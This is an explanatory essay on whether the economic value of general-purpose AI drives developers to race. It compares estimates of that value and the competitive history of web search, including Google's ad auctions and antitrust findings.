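# The economic value of general-purpose AI compared with search engines, and the incentive to race for it

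## The argument that a large prize drives a race

General-purpose AI can learn and perform well nearly any task that people can do. Today's leading models, built by developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are partial versions of it. Many people expect the complete version to be worth more than any earlier software because it could earn money in every industry. Many also argue that such a large prize pushes the developers into a race, in which each spends more and moves faster than it would without competitors. The nearest precedent is web search, which competing firms turned into one of the most profitable businesses in history.

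Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. General-purpose AI would create enormous value.
2. Its developers would keep a good part of that value.
3. The developer in the lead would get much more than the rest.
4. So each developer hurries.

People often shorten this argument to "big prize, therefore race", which leaves out the intermediate steps. The first three steps are predictions about technology and markets, and any of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

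### The terms

In *If We Succeed*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) defines general-purpose AI as a system that would quickly become good at anything people do well, alone or in groups. A single system that could draft a contract, plan a factory and teach a child to read would qualify. A chess program or a search engine would not. Russell writes that a search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, while a chess program is the reverse.

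Companies more often say "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, but they do not agree on what it means. Fortune (2026) reports that several leading AI companies, together worth more than $1 trillion, still say they are racing toward it. When the podcaster Lex Fridman offered Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, a definition based on a company worth $1 billion, Huang replied that AGI had already arrived, then pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. OpenAI's published definition is also economic but far more demanding, because it refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". The disagreement matters for the argument because it is hard to say which company is ahead when they are pursuing different goals.

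In economics, *value created* is the total benefit of a technology to users, customers, workers and owners. An online map that saves a driver an hour creates value even if the driver pays nothing for it. *Value captured* is the part that the firms supplying the technology keep as profit. For the map, this would be advertising income minus running costs. *Consumer surplus* is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay. A reader who would have paid $30 for a $12 book gains a surplus of $18.

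*Net present value* expresses a stream of future income as one sum today, counting later income for less. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, $105 due next year is worth $100 now. For a fixed income that never ends, the sum is the yearly income divided by the rate, so $1 billion a year forever is worth $20 billion. Russell's estimate of $13.5 quadrillion for general-purpose AI is a net present value of this kind. It adds up the extra world output that AI would create, regardless of who receives it.

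### Why search is the comparison

Search is a useful comparison because most of the economic questions people ask about AI can already be answered for search. Rival firms built search engines for profit, and the winner's earnings are in its published accounts, while earnings from general-purpose AI can only be forecast.

The two products have also begun to compete, as people now ask AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT questions they would once have typed into Google. A Fortune profile of Perplexity, a company whose product answers factual questions directly, recalls that people called ChatGPT a "Google killer". Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, liked to say he was replacing the search engine with an "answer engine", and investors reportedly valued the company at $18 billion. This valuation shows that investors are betting some searches will move to AI, though it does not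 show how many already have.

Search engines were already beginning to answer questions directly. Russell notes that by May 2020 Google's Knowledge Graph, a store of 500 billion facts about five billion people, places and things, helped answer more than a third of all queries this way. He also expected that if language understanding improved as much as image recognition had in the previous decade, search engines would read what people had written and reply with answers instead of links. He listed this among the likely gains of the coming decade, well short of general-purpose AI. So an assistant could take Google's traffic without being close to the general-purpose AI that is supposed to be worth quadrillions.

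The main weakness of comparing general-purpose AI with search is that search does only one job. We can learn a good deal from its history about how rival firms divide a market, but much less about how big the market would be for AI that could do nearly every job.

### Where the comparison comes from

The comparison has no obvious original source. Parts of it appear in Russell's work, but it is easy to credit him with more than he wrote.

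The most explicit version comes from Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping AI under human control. He cites a 2018 working paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Felix Eggers and Avinash Gannamaneni, who used online choice experiments to estimate what free services are worth to people. The median American adult in their survey would have wanted at least $17,500 to give up search engines for a year. Russell takes this to imply a global value in the tens of trillions of dollars. He then asks the reader to imagine having a superintelligent machine in a world where nobody has invented search. The machine would provide a search engine, with all that value, "just for the asking". It could also supply any other missing invention that people could have produced, and Russell treats this as the minimum it could do.

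The global figure is rough. Even $17.5 trillion assumes that a billion people value search as highly as the median American in the survey, and most people in the world are much poorer. The survey also measured how much money people would demand to give up search, which can be far more than they would, or could, pay to keep it. Still, the comparison only requires that search be worth a great deal to its users, which is hard to doubt.

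The passage is about value to users. In it, Russell does not discuss search companies' profits or connect that value to a race. A few pages later, he connects value with investment using a different calculation, the net present value of raising living standards worldwide. He writes that such numbers make it unsurprising that companies and countries put tens of billions of dollars a year into AI research, and he calls even those sums "minuscule compared to the size of the prize". The 2022 essay makes the link more directly. Russell argues that the prospect of general-purpose AI is driving massive investment and rivalry between countries because it would bring far greater benefits than a collection of narrow systems. The essay mentions search engines only as examples of what narrow systems do.

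Russell compares AI with search as a source of benefit to users, and separately argues that AI's expected benefits attract money. In these passages, he does not argue that developers race because their prize is far larger than Google's, which would require combining the two points and adding a claim about profit.

An even shorter version of the argument appears on the transcript page for The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), a podcast interview with Russell. The page's summary describes AGI's economic value, given as $15 quadrillion, as an "irresistible magnet" that pulls society toward building it regardless of the danger. This version bases the pull on the value alone and omits who would keep that value and whether it matters who builds AGI first.

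### Value that the makers do not keep

The value people get from a search engine can be very different from what the company earns from it. Users pay no money for search, so if the survey is right, the whole $17,500 is consumer surplus. None of it appears in the company's accounts, which record what advertisers pay.

With AI the gap could be even wider. The blogger Philipp Dubach, in *Is AI Really Eating the World*, supposes that AGI arrives by 2028 and still finds it hard to see why the companies that control the models would do especially well. Several firms already have comparable models and new capabilities spread quickly among them, so several firms would probably reach AGI at about the same time. He argues that serving one more customer costs almost nothing, and that competition would push the price down toward that cost. The gains would go to the firms that use AI, such as an engineering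 company that uses it to develop new materials.

Large models run on expensive chips and a lot of electricity, so "almost nothing" is debatable. But if competition drives the price down to the cost of serving a customer, the developer earns little on each sale whether that cost is high or low. Dubach's argument depends on developers being nearly tied. If one got well ahead and stayed there, it could charge much more, particularly to customers who compare the price with a salary rather than a software subscription. Russell also takes that possibility seriously, and warns that corporations, elites or countries may try to hoard the technology and its benefits.

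### Profit that gives no reason to race

Now suppose the developers do keep a lot of the value. Whether they race depends on how they divide it. To use invented numbers, suppose AI creates $1 trillion of value a year and two developers together keep $100 billion of it. If they split this evenly no matter who finishes first, each gets $50 billion and finishing first adds nothing. If the leader gets $90 billion and the follower $10 billion, finishing first is worth an extra $80 billion a year. That $80 billion is the *contested prize*, the part of the gains that goes to whichever developer leads. Each developer gets at least $10 billion whoever leads.

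In symbols, the contested prize is

V × k × (a − b)

where V is the value created, k is the fraction that the developers keep between them, and a and b are the shares of the leader and the follower. A huge V does not help if either of the other terms is close to zero. If AI turned out ten times more valuable but competition cut the developers' fraction to a tenth of what it was, the reason to race would be exactly as strong as before.

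Developers would still have a reason to hurry if they received equal shares. An income of $50 billion a year forever has a net present value of $1 trillion at a 5 percent discount rate, and a year's delay would cost its owner about $48 billion. But a company with no rivals would lose just as much by waiting, so this incentive does not come from competition. The contested $80 billion a year is worth $1.6 trillion at the same rate, and a developer can lose all of it by coming second.

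A very large prize might even discourage a race. Russell writes in the book that if the pie is "essentially infinite", fighting over shares of it makes little sense, and he compares this to fighting over who gets the most digital copies of a newspaper. The host Robert Wiblin makes a similar point in his introduction to an interview with Russell, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*. He cites Russell's estimate of the value, which others offer as the cause of a race, and argues that such a large prize should in principle remove many reasons for conflict, because countries would gain more by cooperating to secure it than by going to war.

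This is a good argument about what humanity should want, but it is weaker as a prediction of what companies will do. Shareholders in the firm that comes second do not get their money back just because the world has become rich. Market leadership is scarce in the same way as land, raw materials and status, which Russell himself accepts would stay scarce. He also accepts that a country that kept advanced AI to itself could outcompete any rival.

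### What the leader gains, and why the others hurry

Russell's clearest example of a race is self-driving cars. He argues in *Human Compatible* that the first manufacturer with a fully autonomous car would gain a huge market advantage. That advantage would then grow, because more cars on the road would collect more data, which would improve the system and presumably sell more cars. A ride-hailing company such as Uber would soon fail if a competitor had driverless taxis first. He thought the effects of this race were already visible in 2019, when careful engineering seemed to matter less in the industry than "snazzy demos, talent grabs, and premature rollouts".

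All the later steps of the argument are there, but for a narrow product with a fairly definite finishing line, which general-purpose AI may not have. Russell told the writer Martin Ford, in *Stuart J. Russell*, that machines would pass human abilities one dimension at a time, with no single line to cross. If so, one developer might lead in writing software while another leads in medicine, and being "the leader" would be less valuable.

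More recently, Russell has described a different pressure, from investors. On *The Diary Of A CEO*, he said that a chief executive who decided to stop would lose the job, because investors have put up their money to get AGI and reap the benefits. They would quickly move that money elsewhere if a company seemed to be falling behind. Tristan Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports that Russell believes the head of every main AI company wants to "disarm" but cannot do it alone. Analysts still expected American capital expenditure on AI to pass $600 billion in 2026.

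If Russell is right about the investors, developers could race even when the contested prize is small or imaginary, as long as their funders think that coming first matters. The evidence is second-hand, though. It comes from Russell's account of private conversations with executives, and he said he had not discussed the matter with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

Companies in a race may still have a reason to be careful. In the interview with Ford, Russell said that companies selling AI for use in the real world would have a clear economic incentive to keep it under control. He gave the example of a household robot that cooks a cat for dinner because it doesn't understand the cat's sentimental value, which would destroy the domestic robot industry. The incentive works in this case because the people harmed by the mistake also decide whether to buy the robot, but it is weaker where the harm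 would fall on someone else.

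## What general-purpose AI could be worth

The contested prize depends on V, the value that AI creates, and published estimates of V differ by a factor of hundreds. Some of the gap comes from disagreement about what AI will be able to do, but much of it comes from estimating different things. Russell estimates the value of a world in which everyone lives comfortably. Companies seeking investment add up the wages of people whose work AI might do. Economists forecast how fast output will grow, usually over the next ten to twenty-five years.

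### A comfortable living for everyone

Russell asks what it would be worth to give everyone on Earth, sustainably, a living standard that people in a developed country would call respectable. He sets that standard at the 88th percentile in the United States, a choice he admits is somewhat arbitrary. To reach it, world output would have to rise almost tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. He leaves out more exotic uses of AI, such as extending human life indefinitely.

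That is an extra $674 trillion a year. If it lasts forever and the discount rate is 5 percent, its net present value is

$674 trillion ÷ 0.05 = $13,480 trillion

or about $13.5 quadrillion. The answer is very sensitive to the discount rate. At 3 percent the same income is worth $22.5 quadrillion, and at 10 percent it is worth $6.7 quadrillion. There is a decent case for a high rate here. An extra dollar matters less to people who are already rich, so if everyone expected to be ten times richer soon, they would have good reason to count income from that richer time for less.

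The $13.5 quadrillion total also depends on the whole increase arriving at once. Russell's total falls to $9.4 quadrillion if the increase is phased in over ten years, and to $6.8 quadrillion if it takes twenty. Even these schedules are extremely fast. The world economy would have to grow by about 26 percent a year to get from $76 trillion to $750 trillion in ten years, or by about 12 percent a year to get there in twenty. Russell notes that the last tenfold increase in output per person took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010, which works out at about 1.2 percent a year.

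The calculation ignores growth that would have happened without AI, since it compares $750 trillion with $76 trillion forever. If the world economy would have grown by 2 percent a year anyway, subtracting that growth reduces the total by only about $1 quadrillion, because most of the growth comes so late that it is worth very little after discounting.

A much bigger assumption is that AI could produce all this output. Russell supposes that general-purpose AI would use existing technology more effectively and on a larger scale, and he does not rely on revolutionary inventions. Everyone could call on an organization of software agents and robots to design a bridge, improve crop yields or cook dinner for a hundred guests, with no hierarchy of contractors and subcontractors. This would take dexterous robots as well as clever software, and presumably a great deal more energy and material. Russell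 says he is describing what is possible in principle, "politics and economics aside".

So reaching the goal would be worth $13.5 quadrillion, whoever got the money, and the value could still be large even if the assumptions behind that figure were far too optimistic. Russell does not estimate the chance of success, but someone who gave the project only a 1 percent chance would put its expected value at $135 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

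### The market for human work

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who argues against building AGI, writes that AGI is especially attractive to companies because it could replace workers one for one, while lesser AI would only help them or take over some of their tasks. He thinks companies expect that customers will not pay thousands of dollars a year for a tool that raises productivity, but that employers will pay that much to replace an employee. Labor costs make up a substantial part of the roughly $100 trillion world economy, so capturing even a fraction of them would bring in trillions of dollars a year. He adds that most companies and investors avoid discussing this in public.

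By the middle of 2026 they had become less shy. A company that wants to sell shares often publishes its *total addressable market*, the yearly revenue it would have if it won every sale it could conceivably compete for. SpaceX, the rocket company that acquired xAI in February 2026, put its own at $28.5 trillion and called it "the largest actionable total addressable market in human history". Fortune (2026) gives the breakdown, which excludes China and Russia:

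| Market | Yearly size |
|---|---|
| AI: enterprise applications | $22.7 trillion |
| AI: infrastructure | $2.4 trillion |
| AI: consumer subscriptions | $760 billion |
| AI: digital advertising | $600 billion |
| Satellite internet and mobile service | $1.6 trillion |
| Space | $370 billion |

Digital advertising, which pays for web search, makes up about 2 percent of the total. Enterprise applications, meaning AI products for businesses, are nearly forty times larger. If SpaceX were right, AI developers would be competing for a much bigger market than Google's, and most of it would come from enterprise applications.

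The source of the $22.7 trillion figure is unclear. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes the company to prospective shareholders, lists about forty outside sources for its market data. These range from World Bank figures on GDP to a YouGov poll about Americans' trust in AI, but none of the titles concerns wages or business software. SpaceX adds that some of the data rests on its managers' estimates and calculations, and cautions readers not to give such information "undue weight".

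Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive who now researches the economics of AI at Stanford, tries to work out the rest in *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (2026). He notes that the world market for IT and software is only $5 trillion to $6 trillion a year, and infers that the remaining $17 trillion or so must be the wages of white-collar workers whom SpaceX expects AI to replace. By his figures, white-collar workers earn about $9 trillion a year in the United States and $30 trillion worldwide. SpaceX's product plans are consistent with his inference. The company is working with Tesla on Macrohard, a system of AI agents that it hopes will be able to imitate entire digital workflows.

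The link to wages is more explicit for Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company was preparing to claim a market of more than $30 trillion. Anthropic reportedly counted all the work that AI models could complete, rather than starting from what customers spend on software. The Journal's report came out in August, two months before the company published the prospectus that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) analyzes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

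Thirty trillion dollars is about a quarter of world output and nearly as much as the United States produces in a year. Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called the claim an absurdity for that reason. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the market is worldwide and white-collar wages may add up to about that much. A better objection is that a company may not be able to win that spending, however large it is. Nolan recalls that Uber claimed a $6 trillion market in 2019 by valuing all the miles that people travel in their own cars and on public transport, although most of those people had no reason to hire a driver.

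Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist whom Nolan interviewed, expects professional investors to treat Anthropic's figure as a kind of mission statement and base their own forecasts on the company's contracts and products. Small investors are more likely to take it at face value. Anthropic reportedly aims for close to $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade, less than 1 percent of the market it was preparing to claim.

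The wage method can also overstate the developer's revenue. Suppose a clerk earns $60,000 a year and an AI system can do the same job for $6,000. The wage method counts $60,000, but the developer receives only $6,000. The other $54,000 goes to the employer at first, and then to the employer's customers if competing firms make the same saving and cut their prices. Graylin similarly argues that if AI lets bakeries make ten times as much bread, competition will push the price of a $4 loaf down toward $0.40. People could then have ten times as much bread for the same money.

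Wages would change too. In their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a collection of papers from a 2025 conference, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarize a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo. In his model, human wages may eventually converge to the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Employers would then have no reason to pay 2026 salaries for AI, because people would no longer earn them. The $30 trillion market would therefore shrink as AI became better able to do the work.

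The wage method can also underestimate the value created, because it includes only work that people already do. Most of what Russell counts is work that nobody does today because there are too few skilled people or the customers are too poor. A private tutor for every child would be worth a lot, even though few tutors would lose a salary. So AI could create more value than all the wages in the world while its developers collected only a small part of those wages.

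### What economists forecast

The best-known low estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who published *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* in 2024. He was interested in total factor productivity, which rises when a country gets more output from the same amount of labor and capital. According to a standard result in economics called Hulten's theorem, a technology that makes some tasks cheaper raises productivity by about

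share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu took about 20 percent of tasks as exposed to AI, weighting them by pay, and assumed that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of these within ten years. That left 4.6 percent of all tasks. Experiments with early AI tools suggested savings of about 27 percent on labor, which comes to 14.4 percent of total costs once one includes the equipment and buildings that the tasks also need. Multiplying the two gives

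0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or a gain of 0.66 percent over the whole ten years. He treated this as a ceiling, since the experiments had mostly covered tasks that AI could learn easily. As Graylin reports, he thought the most likely figure was below 0.53 percent.

Acemoglu's estimate is low because of the inputs to his formula. If AI halved the cost of half of all tasks, the same formula would give a gain of 25 percent, though it is less accurate for changes that large. Other economists have chosen different inputs, and *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of their estimates. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used ratings of the tasks that GPT-4 could do with additional software, and got gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, up to about twenty times Acemoglu's. A study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that AI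 could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. A projection with the Wharton Budget Model was closer to Acemoglu's estimate, with total gains of 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075.

All these estimates treat AI as a way to make existing work cheaper. If AI could also do the research that leads to new technology, growth might feed on itself, because more output would pay for more AI, which would produce more ideas and still more output. Karger and colleagues cite a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek of models in which growth can keep accelerating this way. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give roughly even odds that growth will rise far above its historical range by 2100 if someone builds AI that can broadly substitute for human labor.

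To find out where opinion lies between these extremes, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. They forecast American economic growth, first based on their overall view of the future and then assuming that AI had reached one of three levels by 2030.

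In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days, and taxis drive themselves anywhere people can drive. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. The researchers counted an ability as achieved only if AI could do the job as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

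The economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. Yet their growth forecasts barely differed from recent experience, as this table of median forecasts shows (the "AI experts" are the company employees and policy researchers together):

| Group | 2025–29, overall view | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall view | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
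| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

American growth had averaged 2.4 percent over the previous five years. The forecast of 2.5 percent is only slightly higher, but eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with expected between 1.9 and 2.1 percent for the same period. A difference of about a percentage point a year compounds, so by 2050 American output would be $54.7 trillion a year in the economists' rapid scenario, compared with $43.7 trillion in their overall forecast, after adjusting for inflation.

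Even though the economists imagined machines that could outdo people at most kinds of work, they predicted slower growth than the United States had between 1951 and 1973, when it averaged about 4.1 percent. Their most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, each of which took decades to have a measurable effect on productivity. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars and shortages of energy, chips and data centers, and some worried that rapid AI progress would cause unrest.

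The forecasters were not very sure of their answers. In the rapid scenario for 2045–49, the median economist gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would be below 1 percent and the same chance that it would be above 7 percent. Some of the AI experts forecast growth well above 10 percent. The sample also has weaknesses. Of the 4,866 experts invited, only 147 finished the survey, and just two of the economists in the final sample came from a list of especially well-known ones. The economists who took part were younger and more European than those invited, but reweighting their answers by experience and region made little difference.

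Graylin uses the survey as evidence against the more extravagant claims about AI, and the medians support him. But he goes too far when he writes that none of the rapid-scenario forecasts doubles trend growth. The AI experts' forecast of 5.3 percent is more than twice the usual rate, and an economy growing at 5.3 percent for 25 years would become about 3.6 times as large.

A more recent working paper shows how much the answer depends on what one assumes about AI. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic's research institute, modeled the economy from 2026 to 2030 as AI takes over a growing share of mental work. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual economic growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by 0.1 points. In their extreme scenario, AI does nearly half of today's mental work by 2030, and the economy grows at 15 percent a year. They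 present the scenarios as illustrations of the model, not predictions, and Anthropic has an interest in people taking the extreme one seriously. But growth of 15 percent a year would be more than enough for Russell's twenty-year phase-in if it lasted two decades and spread to the whole world.

### Why the answers are so far apart

The estimates can be compared in dollars a year. The world Russell describes would produce an extra $674 trillion. SpaceX and Anthropic each claim a market of roughly $30 trillion, and the two markets mostly overlap. The economists' rapid scenario adds $11 trillion to American output by 2050. Acemoglu's 0.66 percent is for the United States, but even applied to the entire world economy of about $120 trillion, it would be a gain of only $0.8 trillion.

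The estimates differ most in how much work the AI does. In Acemoglu's estimate, AI affects fewer than one task in twenty and makes each somewhat cheaper. The addressable markets appear to include nearly all office work. Russell also includes physical work and assumes that AI will do far more of it than people do now.

The size of an addressable market also doesn't reflect how long people take to adopt a technology once it exists. A bank or a hospital might spend years reorganizing itself around AI. Karger and colleagues reminded their respondents that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could all delay its use.

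Some delays would remain however clever AI became. Agrawal and colleagues describe a paper by the economist Ben Jones on such bottlenecks, which include physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption. If developing a new drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of trials, AI that did the thinking instantly would still leave the eight years of trials. Jones concludes that AI that can do a wide range of tasks is worth more than AI that is brilliant at a few. This is a good reason to want general-purpose AI, but it also means that AI that can do only some tasks may add little to growth while the slowest tasks remain.

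The estimates also depend on how many years each method covers. At a 5 percent discount rate, only about 39 percent of the value of a permanent income comes from the first ten years. A ten-year forecast would therefore leave out most of the value even if the benefits began immediately, and nearly all of it if they began in the ninth year.

GDP also leaves out much of what people get from technology. Agrawal and colleagues cite work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz on this problem, which is especially bad for free digital services. Search is an obvious example, since almost none of its value to users shows up in GDP. Graylin cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that better smartphone cameras alone add about 0.63 percentage points a year to a broader measure of welfare. So GDP forecasts probably understate the value that AI will create. They may be a better guide to how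 much money developers could collect, since GDP counts what people pay for.

Some of the assumptions behind older estimates are out of date. When Russell published his estimate in 2022, he described AI's understanding of language as brittle and often parrot-like, and he doubted that more data and computing power would be enough to reach general-purpose AI. Acemoglu based his estimate of cost savings on experiments in which early chatbots helped people with short pieces of writing and customer service. By August 2026, as Nolan reports, AI companies were selling models for whole jobs such as drafting legal documents and writing and reviewing code. Acemoglu's ten-year estimate of 4.6 percent of tasks now looks much too low, at least for work done on a computer. The slow scenario that Karger and colleagues set for 2030 already seems to describe programming in 2026.

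But this progress has not settled the argument about growth. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the economy in 2050 mainly because they expect very capable AI to have different effects, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. We can't learn much from better models about how quickly hospitals will reorganize, or whether anyone can build enough robots and power stations. If the median economist became certain of the rapid scenario, they would raise their growth forecast for 2045–49 by only one percentage point.

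## How competing firms built the search-engine industry

Companies have competed in web search for about thirty years, and an antitrust trial has made public a large amount of evidence about it.

### From many search engines to one

Several companies were already competing for users when Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1998. Two Stanford students had started Yahoo in 1994 as a hand-sorted list of websites, and Lycos grew out of a project at Carnegie Mellon University the same year. In 1995 the computer maker Digital Equipment launched AltaVista, which let people search the full text of millions of pages. Other competitors included Excite and Infoseek.

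Early search engines ranked pages largely by the words on them, so a site's owner could raise its rank by repeating a popular word. Page and Brin also counted the links pointing to each page and gave more weight to links from pages that many others linked to. This was harder to fake and usually put more useful pages first.

By then, several older companies were turning their home pages into portals with news, email and shopping, and some were willing to buy their search results from other firms. Yahoo hired Google to answer its users' searches in 2000, which put Google's results in front of a huge audience. By the time Yahoo switched to its own technology in 2004, more Americans were searching on Google than on Yahoo.

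*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) puts Google's share of the world market at about 90 percent. The main exceptions are China, where Baidu leads, and Russia, where Yandex does.

### Selling clicks by auction

*Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) describes how the pricing of online advertising changed. From 1994, websites mostly sold advertising in bulk. An advertiser negotiated a contract, typically for at least a few thousand dollars a month, and paid a flat fee for every thousand times its ad appeared, whether or not anyone noticed it.

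In 1997 GoTo, later renamed Overture, began selling search ads by the click. Advertisers bid for a search term such as "Hawaii", the highest bidder's link went to the top of the page, and each advertiser paid its own bid whenever someone clicked its link. The auction had a flaw, but a travel agent could now pay only for visitors who had just shown an interest in Hawaii.

Edelman and colleagues explain the flaw using the example of a page with two advertising slots. The top slot gets 200 clicks an hour and the lower one gets 100. Three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2 respectively.

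If everyone pays their own bid, the bids never settle. The second advertiser bids $2.01, enough to beat the third. The first can take the top slot with $2.02, so the second goes to $2.03, the first to $2.04, and so on. Once the top slot costs a little over $3, the second advertiser does better by going back to $2.01 and taking the lower slot, because 100 clicks at a profit of $1.99 each are worth about as much as 200 clicks at a profit of $1 each. The first advertiser then drops to $2.02, and the two start outbidding each other again.

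Advertisers responded by using software that constantly changed their bids. This wasted effort and could also reduce the search engine's revenue. If only the first advertiser had such software and the third never bid above $2, the search engine could earn about $2.02 a click, even if clicks were worth far more to the top two advertisers.

Google introduced a better auction in February 2002. In a *generalized second-price auction*, each advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser one place below (in practice plus a cent, which the example ignores). If all three advertisers bid what a click is worth to them, the result is:

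| Slot | Value of a click to the advertiser | Price per click | Clicks per hour | Payment per hour | Advertiser's profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | $10 | $4 | 200 | $800 | $1,200 |
| Lower | $4 | $2 | 100 | $200 | $200 |

None of the advertisers can gain by changing their bid. The first advertiser could drop to the lower slot and pay only $2 a click, but its profit would fall from $1,200 to $800. The second would have to outbid the first to get the top slot, and would then pay $10 a click for clicks worth $4 each.

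Honest bidding is not always best, though. If the lower slot got 199 clicks instead of 100, the first advertiser could bid $3, fall to the lower slot and make $1,592. In the original example, bids can also settle at lower levels. If the second advertiser bids $3 instead of $4, its own price stays the same, but the first advertiser pays only $600.

That $600 is also what the first advertiser would pay in a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, the standard textbook design, in which each bidder pays for the harm it does to the others. Because of the first advertiser, the third gets no slot and loses 100 clicks worth $2 each, while the second moves down a slot and loses 100 clicks worth $4 each, for a total of $600. Edelman and colleagues prove that Google's auction brings in at least as much as the textbook one, provided bids settle at a point where no advertiser would want to swap places with the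 one above.

So the search engine would collect at least $800 an hour, and $1,000 if everyone bid honestly. The clicks are worth $2,400 an hour to the advertisers who get them, so the search engine would capture between a third and about two-fifths of that value.

The price depends on what other advertisers would pay for the click, and hardly at all on what it costs to answer a search. Suppose a fourth advertiser joined who valued a click at $3. If everyone bid honestly, the price of the lower slot would rise from $2 to $3, and the search engine would earn $1,100 an hour for the same work. Popular search engines especially benefit from this because they have more clicks to sell and usually more advertisers bidding for each.

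Google also multiplied each bid by a quality score, which at first was simply its estimate of how often people would click on the ad. Suppose one advertiser bids $4 a click and gets one click for every hundred people who see its ad, while another bids $3 and gets two. Ranking by bid alone puts the first advertiser on top, and it pays $3 for its one click. Google's method gives them scores of 4 and 6, so the second goes on top. It pays $2 a click, the lowest price that keeps its score level with its rival's, and its two clicks bring in $4. Google earns more, and users see an ad they are more likely to want.

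Yahoo bought Overture in 2003, and Overture adopted the second-price rule too, but Yahoo still ranked ads purely by bid in 2006. Google's revenue in 2005 was $6.14 billion, over 98 percent of it from these auctions. Yahoo's was $5.26 billion, probably more than half of it from auctions. GoTo was the first to auction search ads, by more than four years, but Google made more money from the idea. Google's own improvement didn't stay exclusive for long either, so the auction can't be the main reason Google is still ahead.

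### Why the lead lasted

In August 2024 a federal judge in Washington, Amit Mehta, ruled in *United States v. Google* that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He found that Google's share of American searches rose from 80 percent in 2009 to nearly 90 percent in 2020, when it handled about 95 percent of searches on mobile devices. Microsoft's Bing was second, with about 6 percent of all searches.

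He also found that Google had used its position to charge advertisers more. The Justice Department quotes his finding that Google "profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level" in its slides on the economist Mark Israel, in *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*. A company can raise prices even when it sells by auction. In the example above, a minimum price of $3 a click would raise the cost of the lower slot just as the fourth advertiser did. Advertisers would accept the higher price if they had no other good way to reach the same people.

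Part of the lead comes from fixed costs. A search engine has to copy and index the web before it can answer anyone, and this costs roughly the same for a million users as for a billion. As a hypothetical example, if an index costs $5 billion a year, a company that answers a trillion searches a year pays half a cent per search, while a rival that answers a tenth as many pays five cents. The rival has to cover that higher cost while probably earning less per search.

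A search engine also learns from its users. If most people skip the first result and click on the third, the third should probably move up. Mehta found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and he treated this as an important advantage. Google has long argued that extra data quickly stops being useful.

Allcott and colleagues tested this with Bing's records. They took 43,991 search terms that had not appeared there for a year and tracked how often people clicked on the top result as more people searched for each term. They counted only the improvement that came from changes in which page Bing put on top, because the click rate could also change with who was searching. For example, people who search for a news story early may be more likely to click than those who come later.

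They fitted the formula

r = α + β × (n^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where r is the share of searches that lead to a click on the top result, n is the number of earlier searches for the same term, α is the starting level and β is the value of data. The exponent θ sets how fast the returns diminish. Their estimate of θ is 0.95, which is very close to the case θ = 1, where the formula becomes a logarithm. Going from one search to ten raises the click rate by about 1.4 percentage points, and going from ten to a hundred raises it by about 1.6. The second improvement takes ten times as much data as the first.

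The researchers estimate that Bing's click rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent if it had all of Google's data, a small gain for so much data. This may be an underestimate, because the method relies on strong assumptions and looks only at new search terms, and the researchers call this part more speculative than the rest. But extra data should help most with rare searches, and over 38 percent of searches on Bing are for terms that people enter fewer than 100 times a year. If Google's data were a decisive advantage, the effect should have shown up in those searches.

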